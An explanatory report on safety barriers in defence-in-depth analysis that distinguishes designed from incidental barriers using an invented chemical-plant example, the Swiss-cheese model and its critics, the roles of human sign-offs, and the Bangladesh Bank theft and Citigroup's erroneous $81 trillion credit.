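# Incidental and designed safety barriers in defence-in-depth analysis

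## Safety barriers, defence in depth and the Swiss-cheese model

In safety engineering, a barrier is anything that stops, slows or limits a sequence of events leading to harm. A designed barrier, such as a fire alarm, is one that an organisation puts in place or deliberately keeps at least partly to reduce a given risk. An incidental barrier reduces a risk although nobody put it in place or keeps it for that purpose. For example, a person approving a budget may happen to spot a dangerous mistake. Analysts who study layers of defence usually list only the designed barriers, so automating the budget approval may raise the real risk without changing the calculated risk.

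In an invented example, a chemical plant stores bleach in one tank and acid in another. Acid poured into bleach releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. A department that needs a delivery writes an order, and an accounts clerk approves it if the budget covers it. The clerk is not a chemist but has seen hundreds of these orders, and now and then one looks odd because the price is wrong for that tank's usual product or the plant bought a full load of the same product last week. The clerk rings the department and learns that somebody typed the wrong product code.

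If the clerk misses a wrong order, a tanker arrives at the gate, where a technician samples the liquid and tests whether it belongs in its destination tank. The next barrier is an interlock, a device that blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold. This one keeps the tank's inlet valve shut when a sensor in the filling line detects the wrong acidity.

The hazard, the thing with the potential to do harm, is the reaction between the two liquids. The initiating event, which starts the accident sequence, is the typing of the wrong code. An analyst could also start the sequence later, when a tanker of acid meant for the bleach tank arrives at the gate. The clerk's work then comes before the sequence and is counted only as fewer wrong tankers per year.

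Defence in depth uses several successive barriers so that one failure does not lead to harm. A 2010 survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF lists eight barriers against fires and explosions at a refinery or an offshore platform, from process control and sound pipework through gas detection and fire walls to escape routes. The survey also describes a railway line without such depth. After two trains collided at Åsta in Norway in 2000, a commission of inquiry found that one fault, either in a signal or in a driver's reading of it, had been enough to cause the collision. The line had no automatic train control, which would probably have braked the train in time. The commission added that the railway administration had made changes without analysing the risk of each one, and that an analysis should have revealed the weakness.

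### From energy to cheese

The idea of a barrier comes from injury research. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson proposed classifying the sources of injury by the form of physical energy involved, much as medical researchers classify diseases by cause. William Haddon, a physician, popularized the scheme over the next two decades. In his account, an accident happens when harmful energy reaches a vulnerable object with no effective barrier between them. He listed ten strategies for reducing harm, beginning with preventing the energy from building up (for example, by not driving) and ending with rehabilitating the victim. He argued that the more energy there is, the earlier in the list the countermeasure must be.

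Energy is an awkward measure for some accidents. In an example SINTEF takes from the safety researcher Andrew Hale, a prick from an infected syringe can kill, though it carries no more energy than a prick from a sterile one. The wrong code that the clerk catches on a form also carries almost no energy. The concept of a barrier still applies to such cases if a barrier is understood as a task that something or somebody performs. If a gas detection system is down for maintenance, an operator with a portable meter and a radio can do the same task. Some authors use the word only for physical devices, and this disagreement matters later in the report.

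Nuclear engineers designed plants with one protection behind another: cooling systems, automatic responses to high pressure or temperature, and sealed containment. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace how this practice reached the British psychologist James Reason. Before he turned to accidents, Reason had studied everyday slips, such as the time he spooned cat food into the teapot. In 1981 he met John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, at a conference on human error prompted by the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In 1987 they sketched a model of accidents on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, the head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese, which became famous when Reason used it in a medical journal to explain the model to doctors.

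In the Swiss-cheese model described in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each slice is a layer of defence. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people or on procedures and administrative controls. The holes are weaknesses in a layer. One hole rarely causes harm by itself. An accident happens when the holes in many layers line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

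The holes in the barriers are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", unlike those in real cheese. At the chemical plant, the clerk's hole widens at the end of the financial year, when two hundred orders are waiting. The hole at the gate opens when the technician skips a sample because the queue of tankers has reached the road. A fitter opens a third hole by bypassing the interlock to replace its sensor, and it closes that evening if someone remembers to remove the bypass.

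Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. For example, a plant's product list might give acid and bleach codes that differ in one digit. The list causes no immediate harm, but it makes every tired person who types or reads a code slightly more likely to make a mistake. Such a latent condition can weaken more than one slice at once, which makes the model harder to quantify.

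### Multiplying the barriers

The numbers work as follows. Let *f* be the initiating event frequency, the number of times per year that the first event of the sequence occurs. Each barrier has a pass-through probability, the chance that a hazard reaching it gets past; engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. With *n* barriers in a row,

accident frequency = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

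Suppose flammable gas leaks once a year and two barriers can prevent a fire. The first, a gas detector that shuts the process down, fails one time in ten. The second, an electric ventilation system that disperses the gas, fails one time in twenty. If the gas always ignites when both fail, the frequency of fires is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per year, or one fire in 200 years.

This is right only if the barriers fail independently, because the second factor should be the chance that the ventilation fails *given that the detector has already failed*, which may differ from 0.05. Suppose the power is out in one leak out of a hundred, and neither barrier works without it. An engineer who tested each barrier separately would still measure 0.1 and 0.05, because those figures already include the power cuts. But the chance that both fail is now 0.01 for the power cuts plus about 0.0036 for separate faults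 that coincide. That makes 0.0136, or a fire about every 73 years. The power cuts have nearly tripled the risk, and the engineer could not detect this from the two measured figures.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the extremes of independent and perfectly correlated failure among techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail independently with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If each one fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1. The nine extra techniques then add no protection, and a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as all ten together. Most real sets of barriers presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where is much harder than multiplying the probabilities.

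The source of the first factor also matters. According to SINTEF, analysts assessing risk on Norwegian oil platforms model in detail what may happen after a leak, but not what leads to one. They count the components that could leak and multiply by standard leak frequencies. The result therefore doesn't reflect measures that make a given type of component leak less often, and a company may choose an extra barrier where better maintenance would have done more. An analysis that starts at the gate similarly leaves out the clerk's effect.

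### Critics of the model

The main objection to the Swiss-cheese model is that accidents also come from interactions between parts that may each be working as intended, not only from a row of failed layers. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, classes the model as "complex linear" because it includes managers and latent conditions as well as front-line workers, but still adds causes up along a line. He thinks a model should show how causes and effects act on each other. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises the model more harshly. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls it another version of the domino model of the 1930s and objects that it assumes barriers are independent and treats the alignment of the holes as partly random.

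The two critics also disagree with each other. Leveson (2020) criticises Hollnagel's ideas about safety at length in *Safety III*, and classes his accident model, along with the domino and Swiss-cheese models, as one based on linear chains of events.

The blow-out on the Norwegian platform Snorre A in November 2004 shows how one safety barrier can weaken another. Gas was escaping from a well under the sea and rising around the platform. The crew needed to pump heavy drilling mud into the well to hold back the pressure, and the pumps needed main power to run at sufficient strength. But the main power was off to avoid igniting the gas. A barrier against fire, working as intended, had weakened a barrier against the blow-out. The crew regained control of the well, and nobody was hurt. The Swiss-cheese model could show the weakened barrier as a slice with a hole in it, but would not explain how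 the other barrier had caused the hole.

In 2006, Reason and two colleagues conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but he said the critics expected too much of a picture he had never intended as a scientific model at that level. Larouzee and Le Coze defend him, pointing out that the critics target the simplified version of 2000 and overlook his earlier, more detailed ones. They think the model is valuable because it gives engineers, managers and regulators a common basis for discussion.

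The Swiss-cheese picture may not convey the model well. In 2005 Thomas Perneger showed the picture, with no text, to health professionals who regularly used the model. Most knew that a slice was a protective barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident. Most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier as an answer. They seem to have taken the number of slices as given.

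Reason's answer seems a fair defence of the Swiss-cheese picture as a way to start a discussion, but it does not cover multiplying probabilities. Anyone who multiplies three pass-through probabilities and compares the product with a limit is asserting that the barriers are independent and that the list of them is good enough for the decision. Leveson's complaint about independence then becomes a question about a particular plant, which measurement can sometimes answer.

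AI developers have adopted the same language. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes defence in depth as multiple independent and overlapping layers, illustrates it with a Swiss-cheese diagram, and notes that several developers refer to it in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety.

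### Which slices

Every Swiss-cheese diagram starts from a list of barriers that someone has chosen, and Reason's own list changed over time. In the first published version (1990), only the last of the five planes represented defences. The other four represented senior decision-makers, line management, working conditions and production itself, so even an accounts department would have been included, at least as a possible source of problems. By 1997, Reason's diagram showed only the organisation's defences. Yet in the book containing that version, as quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, he remarked that it is often very hard to tell the productive elements of a system from the protective ones. Pilots and train drivers, for example, are both productive and protective.

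The clerk is sometimes a barrier too. This kind of protection is easy to overlook. Reason observed that people keep systems safe by timely adjustments, and that successful outcomes rarely attract attention. When the clerk phones about a wrong product code, the order is corrected and nobody files an incident report. An engineer drawing the plant's defences would readily include the gate check and the interlock, because the plant installed both to keep the wrong liquid out of the tank. The clerk stops some of the same deliveries while checking the budget. The analyst needs a rule for deciding which of the three count as slices in the model.

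## What separates a designed barrier from an incidental one

Some safety engineers define a barrier as something meant to reduce a risk, and others as anything that does reduce a risk, whatever its purpose. The interlock at the chemical plant meets both definitions, but the accounts clerk, who approves orders to keep spending within the budget, meets only the second.

Norway's petroleum regulator required oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for, but it did not clearly define "barrier", and the companies struggled to know how to comply. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) searched the literature for a common definition and found none. He quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes a barrier as an obstruction "erected (or serving)" to block the way. That wording covers both a designed barrier, such as an interlock installed to stop the wrong liquid, and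 an incidental one, such as the clerk who happens to stop it.

### Definitions by purpose and by effect

Sklet defines safety barriers by their purpose, as physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". He explains that "planned" means that reducing the risk is at least one of their purposes. A pipe on an oil platform exists to carry oil and gas, but it also keeps them from escaping, which Sklet treats as an auxiliary barrier function. His paper was the most cited in the field when Qiao, Huang and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems* (2022).

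The International Union of Railways (UIC) also defines barriers by purpose. Its *Common safety barrier definitions to improve safety and interoperability* (2022) describes them as measures that railway companies must "conscientiously install, operate and/or maintain" as part of managing safety. Examples include trackside sensors that detect overheated wheel bearings and the yellow line along a platform. Every barrier has a purpose, a hazard it controls, and a person or organisation responsible for it. Nobody at the chemical plant is responsible for how many wrong chemicals the clerk catches, so the clerk would not qualify. Some authors require safety to be a barrier's only function, which would also exclude the oil pipe.

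Definitions by effect are at least as old. Taylor's definition, which Qiao and colleagues regard as the first, covers equipment, constructions or rules that "can stop the development of an accident". *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method* (Svenson, 2000), a manual for investigators written for the Swedish nuclear regulator, describes a barrier function as one that can stop an accident sequence before the next event happens. An operator, an instruction or a computer can perform a barrier function, and one operator can perform several. The clerk sometimes keeps a wrong order from becoming a wrong delivery, and so performs a barrier function in Svenson's sense.

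ARAMIS, a European project on risk assessment for hazardous industrial sites that began in 2002, defined a barrier as a part of the system that prevents, limits or mitigates the release of a hazardous agent. This definition also leaves out intentions. Duijm (2017), in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*, narrows it mainly to measures that respond at once to a potentially dangerous situation, and classes scheduled work such as inspections as safety management. He also excludes whatever the plant needs simply to run its process. ARAMIS had listed the wall of a pipe as a barrier, whereas Duijm counts only features such as extra thickness that somebody added for safety. His rule therefore depends on intentions, because an analyst has to find out why the wall is as thick as it is.

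Suppose the chemical plant also has a chlorine detector near the ceiling. Chlorine is about two and a half times as dense as air, so it collects near the floor and does not trigger the detector. If we define barriers by purpose, the detector is a barrier, though a useless one, and the clerk is not. Defining them by effect reverses both classifications.

The two approaches are somewhat closer in practice. UIC asks for evidence that a barrier works before a company includes it in a risk analysis, and the detector should fail that test. Svenson has a category for ineffective barrier functions, and an investigator could put the detector there. He normally leaves out effective ones because his diagrams trace the errors that led to an accident. An order that the clerk corrected would therefore seldom appear in a diagram, so the clerk may go unrecorded even when barriers are defined by effect.

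### Motives and functions

Sociologists had the same difficulty explaining customs and institutions. Robert Merton thought that his colleagues kept confusing people's motives for a practice with its consequences, so in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957) he separated two kinds of helpful consequence. Manifest functions are those that people intend, and latent functions are those that they neither intend nor recognise. For example, the Hopi, a Native American people, held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies did not bring rain, but they gave scattered members a regular occasion to meet, and Merton suggests that this strengthened the group.

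Merton also describes research at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory, where investigators spent about two and a half years testing how lighting affected output. Output rose whether they brightened or dimmed the lights, and also in a comparison group whose lighting they didn't change. They asked only later how being in an experiment affected the workers and their relations with each other. In Merton's view, they had looked only for the effect the lighting was supposed to have. An engineer who tests the interlock every month but never visits the accounts office could miss the clerk in the same way.

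On Merton's definition, catching wrong chemicals is a latent function of the budget approval. But his definition depends on both intention and recognition, and these don't always go together. In their encyclopedia article *Functional Analysis*, Levy and Cancian name the two mixed cases: people may recognise an effect they never intended, or intend an effect without recognising that it occurs. Both cases occur in safety checks.

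Philosophers have argued about what it means for a thing to have a function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. On this account, the budget approval is there because it limits spending, so catching wrong chemicals is only a side effect. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, a philosophy paper with the same title as the encyclopedia article, proposes that something has the function of doing F in a system if it can do F there and this capacity helps explain something the whole system can do. The plant can usually keep acid out of the bleach tank, and a full explanation of how would include the interlock, the gate technician and, for a few orders a year, the clerk. On Cummins's account, the clerk therefore has a protective function, regardless of what the finance department intended.

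In one of Cummins's examples, an ancient building collapses and a piece of stone lands upright in a mosaic. Local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function, but it does not explain how the stone got there. Cummins adds that even a real sundial is there because its maker believed it would work, and that belief could have been false. Similarly, whoever put the chlorine detector near the ceiling presumably believed it would work, although chlorine is heavier than air and collects near the floor.

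A safety analyst can use both Wright's and Cummins's philosophical accounts of "function" without deciding which is right. Wright's helps explain why a check exists, and Cummins's helps explain what the plant would lose without it. Analysts go wrong when they answer one of these questions and assume that the other has the same answer.

### Three questions about a check

An analyst can ask three separate questions about any check and any risk:

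1. Did someone introduce the check, or does someone keep it, at least partly to reduce this risk?
2. Does it reduce this risk?
3. Does anyone know that it does?

Whether a barrier is designed or incidental depends on people's reasons for putting it in place. The evidence for those reasons is in minutes, written procedures and memories, and no test of the equipment can settle the question.

For the second, the analyst compares how often accidents would happen with the check and without it. In the formula for accident frequency, a check reduces the risk if its pass-through probability is below 1, even if another barrier would have stopped the same error. Cummins similarly argues that a person whose right kidney works can do without the left one, yet the left kidney still has the function of removing waste from the blood. The gate technician or the interlock would have stopped nearly all the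 wrong orders that the clerk stops. But if the clerk stops one in five wrong orders and the barriers are independent, accidents would be a quarter more frequent without the clerk.

The third question is difficult because several people may each know only part of the answer. The clerk knows that some orders contain mistakes, but not that one of those mistakes could fill the yard with chlorine. The engineers know about the chlorine risk but don't know about the phone calls. For most purposes, the person who matters is whoever can change or abolish the check, and that person needs to know both facts.

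Knowing that a protection exists also affects how well it works, since people rarely maintain one they are unaware of. In a worked example by Duijm, a check of the recipe for a chemical reactor misses one error in ten under ideal management. When he assumes audit scores of between 75 and 100 per cent for matters such as staffing, competence and procedures, the check misses about one in five. These figures come from a formula with assumed weights, so they illustrate the effect without measuring it. The recipe check has a manager who cares whether it catches errors, but nobody trains the clerk to spot the wrong chemical or counts how often the clerk does so.

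Three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets of answers. Two of them are impossible, because nobody can know that a check reduces a risk if it does not. The chemical plant could contain an example of each of the other six:

| Intended to reduce the risk? | Reduces it? | Does anyone know? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The interlock, which engineers test every month |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hose couplings of different sizes for acid and bleach. The engineer who chose them to prevent mix-ups has retired, and the staff think that the supplier ran out of the usual kind |
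| No | Yes | Yes | A storekeeper who signs for deliveries so that the supplier can prove they arrived, and who sometimes notices a tanker at the wrong tank. The shift supervisor knows this but has never treated it as part of the job |
| No | Yes | No | The accounts clerk |
| Yes | No | No | The chlorine detector near the ceiling |
| No | No | No | A manager's signature on a monthly list of deliveries that are already in the tanks |

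The interlock and the couplings are designed barriers, and the storekeeper and the clerk are incidental ones. The detector and the monthly signature are not barriers against this hazard, even if people believe they are, because a barrier has to actually reduce the risk. If the staff trust the detector, they may take less care with the ventilation, which could make the plant more dangerous than it would be with no detector. The signature may still be useful to the auditors.

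### Hard cases

Many sign-offs have more than one purpose. Suppose the finance director introduced the budget approval to control spending, and the production manager voted for it partly because a second person would then look at every order. The approval is a designed barrier under Sklet's rule, which requires only that risk reduction be one of the purposes. Requiring safety to be the only purpose seems too strict, because it would exclude a check that the production manager deliberately relies on. However, the approval would probably not qualify if the manager had merely hoped it would reduce risk and had no say in the decision.

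Often no record of the original motives survives. The analyst can then ask what objections people would raise if someone proposed abolishing the approval. If a manager would object that the wrong chemicals might get through more often, the plant is keeping the approval partly for safety. If people would discuss only money, the barrier is incidental.

A barrier against one hazard may also stop another. The plant put a fence around its tanks to keep thieves out, but the fence also happens to stop reversing lorries before they hit the pipes, so it is a designed barrier against theft and an incidental one against collisions. Svenson says analysts always identify a barrier function in relation to the system it protects, and UIC's format for describing a barrier includes the hazard it controls. The trackside sensors in UIC's examples have two stated purposes, preventing fires from hot bearings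 and derailments from locked axles, so they are designed barriers against both. A barrier against one hazard can also make another worse, as the power shutdown on Snorre A did.

Whether a barrier is designed or incidental can depend on how broadly the analyst describes the hazard. Suppose the technician at the gate finds ammonia solution in a tanker bound for the bleach tank. Ammonia also produces toxic gases when mixed with bleach, but the people who introduced the sampling were thinking of acid. It seems reasonable to describe the hazard as broadly as they did when they introduced it. If they wanted to keep every wrong liquid out of the tank, the sampling is a designed barrier against ammonia, even if nobody mentioned ammonia. If they were worried only about acid and chose a test that happens to detect ammonia as well, the sampling is an incidental barrier against ammonia.

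An incidental barrier can become a designed one without any change in what it does. Suppose the safety manager hears about the clerk's phone calls and adds a line to the approval procedure telling clerks to query unusual chemical orders. The plant now keeps the approval partly to prevent mix-ups, although the clerk's work hasn't changed. Cummins allows for something similar when he says that a stone has the function of sharpening knives if somebody regularly uses it for that. UIC's rules also don't require a barrier to have started out as one. The company has to name the hazard and make someone responsible. To include the barrier in a risk analysis, it must also record the upkeep and gather evidence that the barrier works. Finding out about the phone calls would not be enough. The shift supervisor knows what the storekeeper notices, but has done nothing to make sure that it continues.

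The change can reverse. If a new finance director deletes the line about chemical orders and nobody else keeps the approval for safety's sake, the clerk is an incidental barrier again. The hose couplings, however, remain a designed barrier even if all the staff forget their purpose, because an engineer chose them to prevent mix-ups. A buyer looking for cheaper couplings could still remove them without realising the risk, just as someone could automate the budget approval. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a designed barrier is safe from being overlooked.

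Delay can also protect, though less obviously. Suppose an order with a wrong code waits three days for approval by a clerk who approves everything without looking. Definitions differ on whether such a delay counts as a barrier. Svenson's barrier function has to stop the next event from happening, but according to Sklet, Hollnagel also allows preventive barriers that only slow events down. Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on what can happen in the meantime. If the person who typed the code has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the mistake on each day of the wait, and nobody can recall the order afterwards, the chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, so the pass-through probability is about 0.73. If nobody looks at the order again, the delay only postpones the accident by three days, and the pass-through probability is 1.

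The protection comes from the wait and the second look together. Sklet calls such parts barrier elements, meaning components that cannot perform the barrier function by themselves. Nobody put either part there to prevent mix-ups, so the barrier they form is incidental. Instant approval would remove it even if the software checked the budget perfectly.

Incidental barriers also differ from pure luck. Philosophers who write about functions discuss a man saved by a silver dollar in his shirt pocket, which deflects a bullet. For Cummins, having a function implies having a disposition, a regular way of behaving in certain circumstances, and a single rescue does not establish one. The pass-through probability lets us judge the coin more precisely. A silver dollar covers perhaps a hundredth of a man's chest, so if he carries one there every day, it might stop one shot in a hundred, which makes it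 a very weak incidental barrier. If he had it with him only that day, it offers even less protection against the next shot. The clerk catches errors more regularly, because wrong product codes tend to leave the same signs on the form, and a person who reads the orders has a chance of noticing them every time.

"Designed" and "incidental" therefore describe a barrier in relation to one hazard at one time, so a check's classification can change. An entry such as "budget approval: incidental barrier" is incomplete because it omits the hazard and the time. A complete entry would record that the clerk's budget approval was an incidental barrier against acid in the bleach tank until March, when the safety manager changed the procedure, and a designed one afterwards.

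## Why human sign-offs exist and how they stop errors they were not meant to catch

A sign-off requires a person to approve something before it goes ahead, such as the clerk's budget approval at the chemical plant. Organisations ask for signatures for many reasons besides controlling spending, and sometimes nobody remembers the reason.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person to take part in a decision that an algorithm could otherwise make alone. The three law professors don't claim that the list is complete, but it also fits most sign-offs that involve no algorithm, such as those at the plant:

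| Role | Why the person is there | Example at the chemical plant | For safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To put right a wrong, ill-fitting or biased decision | The technician who tests what is in the tanker | Often |
| Resilience | To take over, or stop everything, when the system fails | An operator who can close the inlet valve by hand | Yes |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A manager who explains to a department why the plant refused its order | No |
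| Dignitary | To show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A supervisor who hears a driver's side before banning the driver from the site | No |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | The director who signs the contract with the acid supplier | Rarely |
| Stand-in | To show that the organisation has done something | The holder of a second signature, which the plant added after a bad audit | No |
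| Friction | To slow things down | A manager who releases large orders only once a day | Sometimes |
| Warm body | To keep a job in existence | A weighbridge attendant whom the plant employs under a union agreement | No |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A clerk who types handwritten orders into the purchasing software | No |

The last column is only a rough guide. A bank manager who reconsiders a loan that software refused has a corrective role, but the loan endangers nobody. Friction can serve safety or another purpose, such as privacy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a person to approve each high-frequency trade to guard against the risks of very fast trading, and they mention privacy scholars who want to slow down surveillance.

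A company has one employee enter a payment and another release it in order to catch typing errors and theft. The rule is a designed barrier against those two hazards, and at most an incidental barrier against an unrelated hazard such as chlorine in the company's yard.

Signatures required for liability belong to the accountability role. Suppose the plant's insurer requires a named manager to countersign every hazardous load. The insurer may only want to know whom to blame. Crootof and colleagues use the borrowed term "liability sponge" for people who have no real power over an outcome and are there to absorb the blame for it. But the insurer may also hope that a manager who could lose a licence will read the papers more carefully. The countersignature is then partly a safety measure, which is enough to make it a designed barrier under Sklet's rule.

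Sign-offs made out of habit are harder to classify. A manager may sign the monthly order summary only because the previous manager did. The closest role is the stand-in, which for Crootof and colleagues includes people whose presence has become a box-ticking exercise. They suspect that many of the people organisations now place in automated decisions are stand-ins.

One person often fills several of these roles at once, and rule-makers rarely say which they want. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a law that requires an alert person at the wheel of an automated truck. The person might be there to correct the software's mistakes, to save a driver's job or to take the blame for a crash. Each role has different requirements. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, a person who explains a decision only has to understand it, and a person who takes the blame may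 only have to be present. The stated purpose can also be misleading, since people who want to protect jobs have good reason to argue that the jobs prevent errors.

An analyst cannot tell from the words "human approval required" whether the approval is a designed barrier. A person an organisation keeps for show may still catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in might be effective in another role.

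### How a signature can stop an error

The simplest way a sign-off stops errors it was not meant to catch is that the signer reads the document. At the plant, the clerk stops a wrong order only if it looks odd on the form, the clerk notices, and the clerk does something about it. If half of the wrong orders look odd, and the clerk notices two in five of those and always rings the department, the clerk stops 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, or one wrong order in five. New software might show the clerk only the department, the total and the remaining budget. The clerk would still approve the same orders, but almost none of the wrong ones would look odd.

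While an order waits for a signature, new information about it can arrive. For example, the supplier's sales office may call to ask why a customer that buys bleach every month suddenly wants acid. The call only helps if it reaches somebody who can still cancel the order, so a wait over a weekend may be less useful than an hour's wait on a weekday morning.

The signer can also refuse, which many people who spot a mistake cannot do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify ways of involving people in automated decisions by how much the person can change. In their example, a program plans car journeys. If it offers one route, the driver can only take it or ignore it. If it offers several, the driver makes the final choice, and if it asks questions while planning, the driver helps to shape the plan. They argue that people involved throughout have more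 opportunities to find and fix problems. Most sign-offs resemble the single route. For example, a budget approver who can only say yes or no can stop an order but is poorly placed to improve it.

People also work slowly. Suppose a software fault swaps the codes for acid and bleach on every order, and an engineer discovers it after three hours. A clerk who signs 20 orders an hour without reading them will have sent out 60 wrong orders by then, whereas an automatic approval step that handles 1,000 an hour could have sent out 3,000. With the clerk, most of the wrong orders are still in the queue, where the engineer can cancel them.

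Lastly, a sign-off means that a second person knows what is happening. A clerk who approved a load of acid on Monday may hear on Wednesday that the acid tank is already full, and wonder where the load is going. The clerk can catch the error this way even if there was no reason to query the order when signing it.

A sign-off can lose some of these effects and keep others. A manager who signs everything without reading it still causes a delay and limits the pace of work. If a manager reads everything but has no authority to refuse, they can only warn others.

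### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They sent false payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held Bangladesh Bank's dollar account. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, describe 35 orders totalling $951 million. The New York Fed at first rejected all of them because they did not name the correspondent banks that were to pass the money on. The hackers corrected this and resent the orders the same day. Five orders, worth $101 million, then went through automatically, and the Fed held back the other 30.

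The two sides' counts differ slightly. According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a New York court against a Philippine bank and others, the hackers first sent 36 orders. One was complete and went through. The Fed rejected the other 35, and the hackers forgot one of these when they resent them. In both counts, the Fed paid five orders and stopped 30.

The format check existed to make sure payments could be processed. It delayed the thieves by a few hours, but it was night in Dhaka, most staff had gone home, and the weekend was about to begin. The thieves used the time to correct their forms.

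The review that stopped payments mainly checked for breaches of American sanctions. The thieves had opened accounts at a branch of the Philippine bank RCBC in Jupiter Street, Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. In *The Lazarus heist* (White and Lee), the congresswoman Carolyn Maloney recalls Fed staff telling her that this coincidence had held up the transfers. According to *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), the Fed said that it had blocked the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. Fed officials also said that SWIFT and clients such as Bangladesh Bank were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. The sanctions review was thus a designed barrier against payments to sanctioned companies and, on the Fed's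 account, an incidental barrier against theft.

The review saved about $850 million that week, but that doesn't mean it can be expected to stop 30 fraudulent orders out of 35. The orders came from the same thieves, and many apparently shared the same address, so they are closer to one test than to 35. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer that the rescue was a "total fluke". Four of the five orders that the Fed paid also contained "Jupiter", but Fed staff asked Dhaka about them only after the money had gone.

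There were other reasons for suspicion. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day, and none were to individuals. Now dozens arrived in one morning, most of them for individuals. Fed staff noticed, and on the evening of the theft they queried 12 of the orders with Bangladesh Bank, mentioning the individual recipients. But the Fed had no system for spotting unusual patterns as they occurred, and usually looked for them the next day. A person checking payments for sanctions can therefore also notice signs of fraud, though perhaps too late.

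Bangladesh Bank eventually learned from the queries that something was wrong. The hackers had disabled the printer that normally produced a paper record of transfers, and staff in Dhaka first saw the false orders, along with the Fed's questions, when they got the messages to print on Saturday. The hackers had evidently studied the bank's own safeguards and prepared for them, but they seem not to have anticipated the Iranian tanker. Incidental barriers may have a small advantage against attackers, who are less likely to know about them.

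One of the five payments, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where a bank returned it. The usual explanation is that the thieves misspelled the recipient's name. Bangladesh Bank says staff at the receiving bank, Pan Asia Bank, flagged the payment because the order said "Fundation" instead of "Foundation" and because the amount was unusually large. DW's *Typo foils billion-dollar bank heist* credits Deutsche Bank, which was routing the money, and gives the misspelling as "fandation". EMTV cites a Sri Lankan police report that Pan Asia refused to release such a large sum without further verification. Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025) describes a ceremony at which Bangladesh Bank thanked Pan Asia's staff, so their part is fairly clear, although Deutsche Bank may have queried the payment too.

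Whether the barrier was incidental or designed depends on which feature of the payment caught the staff's attention. Banks compare names mainly so that money reaches the right account, so a spelling query that stops a thief is an incidental barrier. A rule that staff must verify unusually large payments is probably there at least partly to catch fraud and money laundering. A designed barrier that gets much less attention than the famous typo may therefore have helped stop the payment too.

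The remaining $81 million reached the four accounts in Manila. Bangladesh Bank alleges that a manager in RCBC's settlements department noticed large sums arriving in accounts that had been idle for months and raised the alarm, and that the bank placed a hold on the accounts. According to the complaint, senior managers lifted the hold about 45 minutes later. Most of the money disappeared into casinos. If the allegations are right, somebody recognised the transactions as suspicious and got them stopped, but it made no difference because others could reverse the decision.

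### Citigroup's $81 trillion

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, report that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said there was no impact on the bank or the client (Fortune, 2025).

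The second official's check was a designed barrier against this kind of error, but it let through an amount that should have looked absurd to anyone who read it. The reports do not explain why. The transaction also waited until the next morning, but no useful information seems to have arrived in that time.

The third employee's catch is harder to classify. Accountants compare balances to find errors in the books, so if this was the employee's job, the check was also a designed barrier, placed after the payment instead of before it. If the employee was looking at the balances for some other reason, the barrier was incidental. Citigroup said its internal controls promptly flagged the mistake, according to Fintech News, but the published accounts leave both possibilities open. The case is therefore stronger evidence that two people can miss a very large error than it is for incidental barriers.

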